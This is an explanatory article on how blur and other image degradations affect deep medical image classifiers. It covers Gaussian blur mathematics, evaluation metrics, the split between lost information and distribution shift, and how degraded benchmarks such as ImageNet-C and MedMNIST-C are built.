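# How blur and other image-quality loss affect deep medical image classifiers, and what tests with synthetic degradation show

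## What blur does to an image, and how classifiers are scored

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, a retinal photograph, a scanned pathology slide or a frame of endoscopy video, and returns a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks. Developers mostly train and test them on good images, but clinics also produce blurred, noisy and badly lit ones, on which a network may perform much worse. To measure the difference, researchers usually take a test set with known diagnoses, degrade the images by a controlled amount and score the network again. They use Gaussian blur most often.

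### From pixels to probabilities

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel in a grey image and three in a colour one. A convolutional network, long the standard design in this field, slides small filters over the grid. Each filter multiplies the pixel values in a patch by a set of weights and adds up the products, so its output is large where the patch resembles a particular pattern, such as a thin dark line or a bright dot. Later layers filter the outputs of earlier ones and shrink the grid, so their outputs depend on larger parts of the image.

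The last layer produces one raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raw scores of 2 for "disease" and 0 for "healthy" give a disease probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the network gives the correct labels a high probability. This does not ensure that the network will be less confident on kinds of images missing from the training set.

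### Gaussian blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights from a two-dimensional bell curve:

G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances, in pixels, from the pixel being calculated, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the bell curve. A larger σ means more blur. At σ = 1 a pixel's old value makes up about 16% of its new one, and at σ = 2 about 4%. The weights sum to one, so blurring doesn't change the image's overall brightness. Mathematicians call this sliding weighted average a convolution, and the network's own filters perform the same arithmetic.

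The bell curve never reaches zero, so software has to cut it off, and the width of the remaining window is the kernel size. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, cut the tails only where they held about one part in a hundred million of the weight, though he notes that practical code can often be less strict. A window about 6σ wide is a common choice. A much narrower window changes the blur. With σ set to 5 and a window of 5 pixels, the remaining weights are almost equal and their standard deviation is about 1.4 pixels. A study that states only the kernel size, or pairs a large σ with a small window, may therefore not have applied the blur a reader would assume.

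Gaussian blur is usually computed by sampling the bell curve at whole-pixel positions. Lindeberg found this accurate once σ exceeds roughly 0.75 to 1 pixel, but poor for very light blur, where σ is much smaller.

What blur does to detail is easiest to see on stripes. Take a pattern of light and dark stripes that repeats f times per pixel, so that f = 0.25 means one full cycle every four pixels. (The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold has f = 0.5.) Gaussian blur leaves the stripes where they are and lowers their contrast to this share of the original:

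M(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

Imaging engineers call such a curve the modulation transfer function. *Automatic Estimation of Modulation Transfer Functions* (2018) describes it as the contrast that remains in a striped test pattern at each frequency, relative to contrast at frequency zero. The formula for the Gaussian also appears in *Operator-Based Information Theory for Imaging* (2026) as exp(−σ²k²/2), where k = 2πf.

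At f = 0.25 the exponent is −1.23 for σ = 1 and −4.93 for σ = 2. The stripes keep 29% of their contrast in one case and 0.7% in the other. Coarser patterns fare much better:

| σ (pixels) | Stripes 20 pixels apart | 10 pixels apart | 4 pixels apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 95% | 73% |
| 1 | 95% | 82% | 29% |
| 2 | 82% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 45% | 4% | under 0.001% |

The percentages depend only on the product of σ and f, so they repeat along the diagonals. If a pattern is twice as coarse, it takes twice the σ to produce the same percentage.

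In theory, a sharpening filter could reverse the loss by dividing by the formula, which never reaches zero, but real images contain noise and store brightness in whole steps, commonly 256. If stripes that repeat every four pixels differ by 20 grey levels, a blur of σ = 2 reduces the difference to 0.14 of a level, which rounding normally erases. *Operator-Based Information Theory for Imaging* describes the general case, in which a growing number of fine patterns drop below a threshold of recoverability.

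Edges become less steep as blur increases. Bergstrom, Conran and Messinger (2023), in *Gaussian Blur and Relative Edge Response*, derived the slope of a perfectly sharp edge after blurring as 1/(σ√(2π)), where σ is the width of the blur in pixels. Brightness rises by about 40% of the full step per pixel at σ = 1 and by about 20% at σ = 2. On synthetic edges, the formula agreed well with measurement when σ was about one pixel or more.

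Two blurs in a row multiply their effects on contrast, so the exponents add:

exp(−2π²σ₀²f²) × exp(−2π²σ₁²f²) = exp(−2π²(σ₀² + σ₁²)f²)

Adding a Gaussian blur of σ₁ to an image that already has a Gaussian blur of σ₀ gives a single Gaussian blur with σ = √(σ₀² + σ₁²). No original image is perfectly sharp, and the same added blur is a harsher test on a sharp collection than on a soft one. If the camera has already blurred an image by about 1 pixel, an added blur of σ = 1 brings the total to 1.41, an increase of 41%. If the camera's blur was 2 pixels, the same addition brings the total to 2.24, an increase of only 12%.

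Resizing also changes σ. When Bergstrom and colleagues shrank their test images after blurring, σ shrank by the same ratio. A blur of σ = 8 on a photograph 2,000 pixels wide becomes about σ = 1 if the software then shrinks the photograph to 250 pixels wide for the network. Two studies that both report σ = 2 may therefore have applied very different amounts of blur if one blurred before resizing and the other after.

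### Where unsharpness comes from

Few real causes of blur closely follow a Gaussian, or bell curve. When a lens is out of focus, each point spreads into the shape of the lens opening. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) therefore simulates defocus with a disc, steady movement with a straight bar and camera shake with an irregular path. *Image Deconvolution with Deep Image and Kernel Priors* (2019) also uses separate kernels for defocus and motion, and reserves the Gaussian for atmospheric turbulence, which does not affect clinical images.

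Defocus is the typical fault of slide scanners. Their microscope lenses have a very shallow depth of focus, so a fold in the tissue or a wrong height setting puts part of the slide out of focus. In fundus cameras, which photograph the retina through the pupil, both defocus and eye movement cause blur. A cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens, scatters light, which softens detail and adds a pale haze over the whole photograph. A single Gaussian describes this effect badly. Water or mucus on an endoscope lens blurs only part of the frame, so no single kernel fits the whole image.

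X-ray imaging uses no lens, so sharpness depends on the focal spot, the small area of the tube that emits the rays. A wide spot gives shadows soft edges, as a wide lamp does. *Cochlear implant radiography* lists as remedies a small focal spot, a long distance from tube to detector, a short distance from patient to detector, and a patient who keeps still. In breast tomosynthesis, the tube moves in an arc for a series of exposures, and this movement can stretch the spot. *X-ray source motion blur modeling and deblurring with generative diffusion* models the spot as a rectangle and calculates that it lengthens from 0.3 mm to about 2.2 mm during each pulse on one widely used machine. Stopping the tube for each exposure avoids this but takes longer, as *Focal spot motion in digital breast tomosynthesis* (Schaeffer, Hulme and Rubinstein, 2026) explains. Movement of the patient or an organ blurs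 the image in a similar way, because the detector adds up everything that reaches it while it is active. *Experimental quantification of frame‐level active window duration and duty cycle* therefore models the recorded signal as an average of the moving object over that time.

Blur from the detector itself is closer to a Gaussian. In the storage-phosphor plates used for computed radiography, a laser beam 50 to 100 micrometres wide reads out the image, and *Storage Phosphors for Medical Imaging* describes how the light spreads into a halo that may be several hundred micrometres across. A Gaussian can also be a fair approximation when several independent blurs of similar size act one after another, because their combined kernel tends towards a bell curve whatever the shape of each. This reasoning does not apply when a single cause dominates, such as bad defocus or a patient coughing.

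Two blurs with the same standard deviation can affect an image differently if their shapes differ. Averaging seven pixels in a row, a crude model of sideways movement, gives a blur with a standard deviation of exactly 2 pixels. Stripes that run along the movement lose no contrast, while stripes four pixels apart that lie across it keep 14% of their contrast, with light and dark swapped. A Gaussian blur with the same standard deviation leaves those stripes with 0.7%. Bergstrom and colleagues fitted the nearest Gaussian to a range of simulated lens systems and found that edges blurred by the Gaussian had a different slope from edges blurred by the simulated lens. They judge the approximation reasonable only in limited circumstances. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that copes with Gaussian blur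 may still fail under defocus or motion blur that looks much the same.

### Other defects, and measures of change

Blur rarely comes alone. Four other defects recur in tests of medical classifiers:

- Noise is random variation in pixel values, from too little light or too low an X-ray dose, or from the electronics.
- Compression, most often JPEG, discards fine detail to save storage and can leave visible blocks.
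- Low resolution means too few pixels for the detail in question; enlarging such an image makes it blocky without bringing the detail back.
- Exposure errors make the picture too dark or too bright, and where pixels hit pure black or white the detail is gone.

To state how far a defect has moved an image from its original, researchers commonly use two measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels:

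PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. The unit is the decibel, and a higher value means the image is closer to the original. At 20 dB the typical pixel error is a tenth of the full brightness range.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images a, b in small windows:

SSIM = (2m_a·m_b + c₁)(2s_ab + c₂) / ((m_a² + m_b² + c₁)(s_a² + s_b² + c₂))

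The m terms are the mean brightness of each window, s_a² and s_b² are the variances, s_ab is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical images score 1.

Neither PSNR nor SSIM measures how much harder the diagnosis has become. Becker and colleagues measured both on everyday photographs, with each defect at five severity levels. Gaussian blur lowered PSNR from 27.5 dB at the mildest level to 20.8 dB at the strongest. The mildest brightness change already gave 21.7 dB, nearly as low as the strongest blur, though a slightly brighter photograph keeps most of its edges. The mildest contrast change lowered SSIM by 0.111, more than the strongest blur did (0.032). Becker and colleagues therefore treat both measures as descriptions of distortion, not as predictors of task difficulty. Both also require the clean original for comparison, which a naturally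 blurred clinical image does not have.

Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and Strzelecki (2026) argue in *Image Quality Assessment Methods in Clinical Diagnostic Imaging* that image quality depends on the task, since searching for tiny calcifications and measuring blood flow place different demands on the same scanner.

### Scoring the classifier

Suppose a network gives each of ten patients a probability of disease. The four who have the disease get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The six healthy ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The clinic flags everyone above a threshold of 0.5.

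Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the network classifies as diseased, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it classifies as healthy, here five of six, or 83%. Accuracy is the share of all patients classified correctly, here eight of ten, or 80%. Accuracy can mislead when a disease is rare. If 5% of patients are ill, a program that labels everybody healthy is 95% accurate. Balanced error corrects for this by giving each class equal weight. It is one minus the average of the accuracies within each class, which in the example is 1 − (0.75 + 0.83)/2, or 0.21. The program that labels everybody healthy has a balanced error of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

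A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. In the example, a threshold of 0.25 raises sensitivity to 100% and lowers specificity to 67%. Obuchowicz and colleagues describe the same trade-off in a real regression model that screens for a widened aorta using measurements from chest X-rays. At a deliberately cautious threshold, the model had 100% sensitivity and 54% specificity.

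The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The ten patients form 24 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, and the diseased patient scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.875. The aorta model's AUC was 0.884.

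Blur might harm a classifier in ways that AUC does not measure. If blurring halved all ten probabilities, the order of the patients would not change and the AUC would stay at 0.875. But the highest score would now be 0.45, so a clinic that kept its threshold at 0.5 would miss every diseased patient. Readers of a blur study that reports only AUC therefore can't tell how the classifier would perform at the threshold used in practice.

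The remaining measures concern how sure the network is. Entropy summarises how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σ p_i · log p_i

With two classes and base-2 logarithms, H ranges from 0, when all the probability is on one class, to 1, when it is split evenly. The patient at 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47, and the one at 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97. With K classes the maximum is log K, so dividing H by log K puts tasks with different numbers of classes on the same scale.

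A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. In the example, its average confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the class it chooses, is 0.77. This is close to its accuracy of 0.80, though ten patients are far too few to judge by. If blur cut accuracy to 0.60 and left average confidence at 0.77, the network would be overconfident by 17 percentage points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups cases by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

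Definitions of confidence vary enough to change whether a classifier looks well calibrated. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models that answer questions about medical images, defines confidence as 1 − H/log K and reports average confidence minus accuracy. With two classes, this formula converts a probability of 0.9 into a confidence of 0.53. A classifier that always answered with 0.9 and was right nine times in ten would be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense but would look heavily underconfident on this scale. The measure is better suited to tracking one model as its images get worse than to judging whether its probabilities match how often it is right.

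All these scores need a baseline, which is the same model's performance on the same images before degradation. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, report both the error on degraded images and its increase over the clean error, because the two can rank models differently. For example, a network whose AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.85 under blur has a much larger drop than one whose AUC falls from 0.84 to 0.82, but it still scores higher on the blurred images.

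## Why blur should reduce accuracy: theory

Blur can reduce a classifier's accuracy in two ways. It may destroy the evidence for a diagnosis, in which case no classifier can recover it and a better image is needed. Or the evidence may survive in a form that was absent from the training images. This is distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on, and further training can correct it.

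Distribution shift and information loss can each occur alone. *Augment like there's no tomorrow* (2022) uses colour inversion as an example of pure distribution shift. Inversion replaces every pixel value x with 255 − x, and a second inversion restores the original exactly, so no information is lost. In the paper's hypothetical example, a network's accuracy might still fall from 90% to 50%. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022), a study of networks that reconstruct MRI scans, describes the reverse case. One artificial change to the images reduced performance, but a network trained on the changed images would have done hardly any better. Blur usually combines the two causes, in proportions that depend on the diagnosis.

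### Lost information

Take a lesion that appears as a bright spot, with a brightness profile shaped like a bell curve of standard deviation s pixels. Gaussian blur turns it into a wider bell curve, with standard deviation √(s² + σ²). The total brightness of the spot stays the same but spreads over a larger area, so the peak contrast falls to this share of the original:

s² / (s² + σ²)

At σ = 4, a spot with s = 2 keeps 4/20 (20%) of its contrast, while a spot with s = 10 keeps 100/116 (86%).

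| Spot width s (pixels) | Contrast kept at σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 96% | 86% | 61% |
| 10 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

A thin line, such as a small blood vessel, keeps more of its contrast than a spot does because blur spreads it only sideways. It keeps s/√(s² + σ²) of its contrast, or 45% for s = 2 and σ = 4. The middle of a large uniform patch keeps nearly all its contrast, and only the border softens.

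Lower contrast is not yet lost information, since in exact arithmetic software could undo a Gaussian blur completely. Lébl, Šroubek and Flusser (2023), in *Impact of Image Blur on Classification and Augmentation of Deep Convolutional Networks*, describe why this fails on real images. They model a recorded image as

g = f ∗ h + n

where f is the sharp scene, h is the blur kernel, ∗ is convolution and n is noise. Reversing the blur also amplifies the noise.

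Rounding errors grow in the same way. To restore stripes four pixels apart after a blur of σ = 2, software has to multiply their remaining contrast by 139, so a typical rounding error of 0.3 of a grey level grows to about 40 levels. For the finest stripes the pixel grid can hold, the multiplier is about 370 million. As Lébl and colleagues point out, infinitely many sharp images fit the same blurred one, and a restoration method needs prior knowledge to choose among them. Knowledge of what retinas usually look like can make the result plausible, but it can't show whether a particular patient had a tiny bleed that the blur erased.

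How much blur harms diagnosis also depends on whether it occurs before or after the noise is added. In a badly focused camera, the lens blurs the scene and the sensor then adds noise at full strength. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and the position of the spot is known, the best possible detector combines evidence from the whole spot. Its signal-to-noise ratio falls to s/√(s² + σ²) times the sharp value. This loss is smaller than the loss of peak contrast because the blurred spot covers more pixels. For a detector with an AUC of 0.98 on sharp images, defocus of σ = 4 would reduce the AUC to 0.82 for a spot with s = 2, but would barely change it for a spot with s = 10.

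Synthetic blur is usually applied to an image that already contains noise, so it smooths the noise too. At σ = 2, independent pixel noise drops to 14% of its strength while a spot with s = 2 keeps 50% of its peak, so the spot stands out more clearly. Blurring adds no information, but a network that had not learned to average out noise might do slightly better on the blurred image. In this idealised case, synthetic blur destroys information only through rounding and the cut-off at the image border, so it should be milder than optical blur of the same σ.

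### Which diagnoses should suffer first

By this calculation, blur should first harm diagnoses that depend on small, faint and isolated spots, such as microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can indicate breast cancer. *Artificial Neural Networks in Mammography Interpretation and Diagnostic Decision Making* gives their size as 0.1 to 1 mm. If pixels are 0.1 mm wide, the blur has σ = 2 pixels, and deposits are bell-shaped, with size measured as the width at half the peak brightness, then a 0.3 mm deposit keeps 29% of its peak contrast, a 1 mm deposit keeps 82%, and a 10 mm mass keeps more than 99%.

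The same disease can produce signs of very different sizes. A breast mass may remain obvious under blur while the thin lines that radiate from it disappear. A classifier could then still find the mass but have less evidence that it is malignant. In retinal photographs, microaneurysms (dot-like swellings of the smallest vessels, and an early sign of diabetic eye disease) should fade before large bleeds do, so accuracy should fall for mild disease before it falls for advanced disease. On chest X-rays, the hairline edge of a collapsed lung should fade long before the outline of an enlarged heart. Blur mixes neighbouring colours but does not change the overall tint, so diagnoses that depend on broad areas of colour should be the last to lose accuracy.

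These predictions concern size in pixels when the blur occurs, so resizing matters again. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026), which classifies cells in patches of only 40 × 40 pixels, applies blur either before or after shrinking the patches. When it blurs before shrinking, it multiplies σ by the ratio of the original size to the final size, so that both blurs are about equally strong in the final patch. Shrinking can itself erase a small lesion, so a network that receives small images may look robust to blur only because shrinking had already removed the fine detail.

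### Unfamiliar images

The network can lose evidence that survives the blur, because its filters were tuned on sharp images. Suppose a filter outputs 10 where it meets a thin dark line. The network then subtracts 6 and sets any negative result to zero, a common step between layers, so it passes on 4. If blur halves the line's contrast, the filter outputs 5, and nothing from this filter reaches the later layers even though half the contrast is still in the image. Training on blurred images could correct this by reducing the amount the network subtracts.

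Clinical images show this kind of shift even without synthetic blur. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) reports large differences in sharpness between collections of pathology slides from different centres and scanners.

How badly the shift affects a network depends on which features it uses. According to the best-known account, convolutional networks rely on texture, which is mostly fine detail. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 96% of the time. Those of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on everyday photographs, matched the texture 78% of the time.

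Reliance on texture does not seem to be the whole explanation, because a network that relied more on shape coped no better with blur. Geirhos and colleagues trained this network on photographs whose textures they had replaced with the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which raised its share of shape decisions from 22% to 81%. It withstood every other distortion they tested better than the ordinary network did. They suggest that the paintings contained too much fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

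Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original interpretation. They note that the borrowed textures also contained pieces of shape and covered the background as well as the object. In their experiment, they removed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% after a filter smoothed texture but preserved edges. It kept only 28% when the photographs were cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled, which breaks up small contours. People kept 98% after smoothing and 76% after shuffling. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62% after shuffling. Much of the weakness therefore came from the training, not the network's design.

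The shuffling result probably overstates how much the network needs small contours, because shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. Burgert and colleagues checked this by laying the grid lines from an 8 × 8 shuffle over intact photographs. The lines alone cut the standard network's score to 0.54, compared with 0.07 when the pieces were shuffled. Removing a feature also makes the image unfamiliar, so the experiment does not fully separate errors caused by the missing feature from errors caused by the unfamiliar image.

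Their findings change the explanation for blur's effect more than the prediction, since Gaussian blur both removes texture and softens small contours. At σ = 2, it left 31% of the fine-detail energy in their test photographs, and the brightness gradients of the blurred images had a correlation of only 0.58 with those of the originals. The edge-preserving filter left 49% of the energy, with a gradient correlation of about 0.85. A network that relied on either texture or small contours should therefore be less accurate on blurred images.

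Medical networks vary more in how much they rely on texture. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five public medical image collections. Removing texture reduced accuracy moderately on tissue slides and blood cells but had little effect on retinal photographs and skin lesions. Removing colour reduced accuracy more than removing texture in most of the collections that had colour images. The retinal result seems to contradict the prediction about microaneurysms, but the network classified only 57.5% of the unaltered retinal images correctly, so it may never have learned to use such small signs.

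*M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) measured how far blur can move a brain MRI image from familiar ones. It added either Gaussian blur or random noise to 500 real scan slices from a public collection of brain tumour cases. A blur radius of 2 pixels and noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the brightness range both gave a PSNR of about 28 dB, so the damage was about equal by that measure.

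They then calculated alpha-precision, the share of altered images that still fall within the distribution of real ones. An altered image counts as within the distribution if it is no farther from some real image than that image's fifth-nearest real neighbour. Alpha-precision was 0.384 for the noisy images (192 of 500) and 0.006 for the blurred ones (3 of 500). Nishankar and colleagues infer that fine texture largely defines this collection, and that blur removes the texture while noise partly preserves it.

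This supports the idea that blur causes a large distribution shift, and is another reason not to assume that images with equal PSNR are equally difficult. But the experiment involved no diagnosis. A large tumour could remain clearly visible in a slice outside the real distribution, as it would if the brightness were inverted.

### How to separate the two causes

To find out how much of a loss comes from each cause, researchers can train a second network on images with the same blur as the test images. This removes the distribution shift, and whatever loss remains is an estimate of the lost information. If A(train, test) is the accuracy for a given pair of training and test images, the total loss splits into two parts:

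A(sharp, sharp) − A(sharp, blurred) = [A(sharp, sharp) − A(blurred, blurred)] + [A(blurred, blurred) − A(sharp, blurred)]

Suppose a network trained on sharp images is 90% accurate on sharp images and 60% accurate on blurred ones, while a network trained on blurred images is 80% accurate on blurred ones. Training on blurred images recovers 20 of the 30 lost points, so those 20 count as distribution shift and the remaining 10 as lost information.

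*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment of this kind on mammograms. Ten radiologists and five trained copies of a network judged the same 720 screening examinations at nine strengths of Gaussian blur, from none to severe. Each radiologist saw each examination only once, at a random strength, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the radiologists' judgments at the other strengths. The main outcome was how well the predictions separated cancers from other cases.

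Blur made both the radiologists and the networks worse at detecting microcalcifications. Training the networks on blurred mammograms reduced this drop in performance, but not significantly. For soft tissue lesions, which include masses, blur had no effect on the radiologists but harmed the networks trained on ordinary mammograms. After training on blurred mammograms, the networks separated soft tissue cancers from other cases equally well at every strength of blur. This matches the lesion calculation, since blur destroyed evidence about microcalcifications but left enough evidence about larger lesions for a retrained network to use.

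Makino and colleagues also blurred only the inside or only the outside of the regions that radiologists found most suspicious. Much of the fine detail that the networks had used for soft tissue lesions lay outside these regions. The retrained networks worked without this detail, so the original networks had not needed to depend on it.

How much information blur destroys depends on the task as well as on the blur. Lébl and colleagues trained and tested networks on the same kind of Gaussian blur. One network still recognised 38 faces with 99.9% accuracy, each known from a single photograph. Another, which sorted photographs into five kinds of animal, reached 70%, compared with 86% on sharp images.

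This split between lost information and distribution shift is only an estimate. A network trained on blurred images may miss evidence that is still there because it had too few examples or an unsuitable design. Attributing all the accuracy loss that remains after retraining to lost information can therefore overstate that effect and understate the effect of distribution shift. Retraining at one strength of blur also does not show how the network would perform at another.

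### What the theory cannot predict

The lesion formula gives the order in which signs should fade, but not the σ at which a particular network will start to fail. That σ depends on which signs the network uses, how much contrast they had before blurring, and where the clinic sets its threshold.

The theory also cannot predict whether blur will cause missed disease or false alarms. Two networks could learn the same task from different signs. One detects a small bright spot that only diseased patients have. Its disease score starts at −2 and rises by 4 if the spot is present. The other detects a fine texture that only healthy tissue has. Its disease score starts at +2 and falls by 4 if the texture is present. With the score for "healthy" fixed at zero, both networks give every diseased patient a disease probability of 0.88 and every healthy patient 0.12.

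No test on sharp images can distinguish the two networks, but blur strong enough to erase both the spot and the texture leaves each with only its starting score. The spot-based network then gives every patient a 0.12 probability of disease and misses every case, while the texture-based network gives every patient 0.88 and flags all the healthy ones.

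## How degraded test sets are built, and what benchmarks across imaging types find

Researchers can't work out from theory the σ at which a particular network starts to fail, so they have to measure it. Blurring good images with software has several advantages over collecting naturally blurred ones.

### Reasons for degrading good images

One reason researchers blur sharp retinal photographs themselves is that they can keep the diagnosis a specialist made from the sharp version. A specialist grading a photograph that was already badly blurred may not be able to see small signs of disease, so the recorded diagnosis may be wrong or missing.

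Naturally blurred images also tend to differ from sharp ones in other ways. Patients who cannot keep still for an X-ray may be sicker than those who can, and patients with cataracts are usually older. If a network does worse on their images, the cause may be age, illness or a different camera rather than the blur. Software can change only the blur by a chosen amount, so researchers can measure how accuracy falls as σ increases.

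Each image also serves as its own control, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 sharp images with 90% accuracy. After blurring, 60 correct answers become wrong and 10 wrong answers become correct, so accuracy drops to 85%. The standard error of this 5-point drop is about 0.8 points. If the blurred images came from 1,000 other patients, it would be about 1.5 points, and the researchers would need more than 3,000 images in each group to match the paired test's precision.

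The label still gives the patient's diagnosis, though, even when the blur is so strong that no expert could make that diagnosis from the image. Wrong answers on such images still count as the network's errors.

### From coeliac endoscopy to ImageNet-C

Medical researchers were simulating blur before deep networks became standard. Hegenbart, Uhl and Vécsei (2015) review programs for detecting coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that can destroy the finger-like projections lining the small intestine, in *Survey on computer aided decision support for diagnosis of celiac disease*. Developers had mostly tested these programs on hand-picked image regions, which Hegenbart and colleagues concede may be unrealistic.

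In one study from the survey, Hegenbart's group simulated blur, bubbles, noise and reflections to examine each effect separately on images with a known diagnosis. Their programs described texture with local binary patterns, which record how each pixel's brightness compares with that of its neighbours. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most, while bubbles and reflections affected only some versions of the method.

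The survey also warns that baseline accuracy on clean images can be inflated. Many medical collections hold several images of each patient, and a program can score too well if it trains on some of a patient's images and is tested on others. Hegenbart and colleagues report one case in which accuracy was 90% when the test left out one image at a time, but 83% on a properly separate set. An inflated baseline would distort any measured drop in accuracy.

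Early robustness tests of deep networks each used different defects and severity levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed set so that researchers could not pick the defects that suited their method. They built ImageNet-C by applying 15 defects, each at five severity levels, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Four of the 15 are blurs: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. Gaussian blur is only in a separate set of four defects that researchers may use to check a method during development.

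Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test defects and ask anyone who does so to state this clearly. Training on them would make the score overstate how well a network handles defects that were not in its training data.

Their results showed why the clean baseline matters. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, misclassified 43.5% of the clean photographs, and the later ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9%. Averaged over the defects, ResNet-50 made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on the degraded photographs, but the increase in its error rate from clean to degraded photographs was 105% of AlexNet's. ResNet-50's advantage on degraded photographs therefore came mainly from its higher accuracy on clean ones.

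Researchers then built medical versions of ImageNet-C for skin lesions, pathology slides and blood cells. These used different measures, from plain accuracy to several kinds of corruption error, so their results are hard to compare. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) applied the ImageNet-C method to many imaging types and scored them all the same way.

### Choosing the defects and their strength

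Researchers first decide which defects to include. They can apply the same defects to every kind of image, which makes imaging types easier to compare, or match the defects to the equipment. Di Salvo and colleagues did the latter, drawing on earlier studies of artefacts. They added air bubbles and stain deposits to pathology slides, speckle noise to ultrasound, and black corners to skin photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier.

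They then assign a setting to each severity level. YAMLE, a machine-learning code library, contains a version of the ImageNet-C code adapted to other image sizes. For images more than 64 pixels wide, its five levels of Gaussian blur are σ = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The contrast formula gives what remains of striped patterns at each level:

| Severity level | σ (pixels) | Stripes 20 pixels apart | Stripes 10 pixels apart |
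|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 82% |
| 2 | 2 | 82% | 45% |
| 3 | 3 | 64% | 17% |
| 4 | 4 | 45% | 4% |
| 5 | 6 | 17% | under 0.1% |

The damage therefore increases unevenly from level to level. Most of it happens by level 3 for a sign about as fine as the 10-pixel stripes, while the biggest loss for a coarser sign comes between levels 4 and 5.

The strength of the blur at a given severity level also depends on image size. The same code uses σ from 0.5 to 1.5 for images 64 pixels wide, and from 0.4 to 1 for images of 32 pixels or less. Above 64 pixels, σ no longer changes with size. At level 5, it is 2.7% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only 0.6% of the width of a 1,000-pixel image, where the blur would be much less noticeable.

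The same level can also mean different strengths for different kinds of blur. YAMLE simulates defocus with discs of radius 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels. The standard deviation of a uniform disc along one direction is half its radius, so these discs have standard deviations of 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5 pixels. By this measure, defocus blur matches Gaussian blur at levels 2 to 4, but is stronger at level 1 and weaker at level 5.

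### Applying the blur

Whether the software blurs before or after resizing can matter more than the choice of severity level. If it shrinks a photograph from 2,000 pixels wide to 224 for the network, a blur of σ = 4 pixels applied beforehand becomes 4 × 224/2,000, or about 0.45 pixels, in the small image. Stripes 10 pixels apart in the small image then keep 96% of their contrast. If the software applies σ = 4 after shrinking instead, they keep 4%. Producing that much blur beforehand would require a σ of about 36 on the large photograph.

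Both procedures are valid. Blurring first is closer to what happens in a camera, while blurring afterwards keeps the amount of blur in the network's input constant.

Papers that report only the kernel size leave readers to work out σ from the software's defaults. In OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, a programmer can set the kernel size k and leave σ at zero. The software then calculates σ with a formula in OpenCV's *Image Filtering* documentation:

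σ = 0.3 × ((k − 1)/2 − 1) + 0.8

A kernel size of 19 gives σ = 3.2, and a kernel size of 49 gives σ = 7.7. Mistaking 49 for σ would overestimate the blur more than sixfold.

The formula applies only if the programmer has not set σ. With σ fixed at 1, a 49-pixel kernel produces almost the same blur as a 7-pixel one, because the weights are almost zero beyond three pixels from the centre. An experiment that increased only the kernel size would make a network appear immune to blur. The OpenCV documentation recommends setting both values, partly because the default may change in future versions.

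A small window can also weaken the stronger levels of a benchmark. YAMLE's motion blur uses bell-curve weights along a line, and σ rises from 8 at level 3 to 12 at level 4. But the window stays 31 pixels wide and cuts off more of the wider curve, so the actual standard deviation rises only from about 7 to about 8 pixels.

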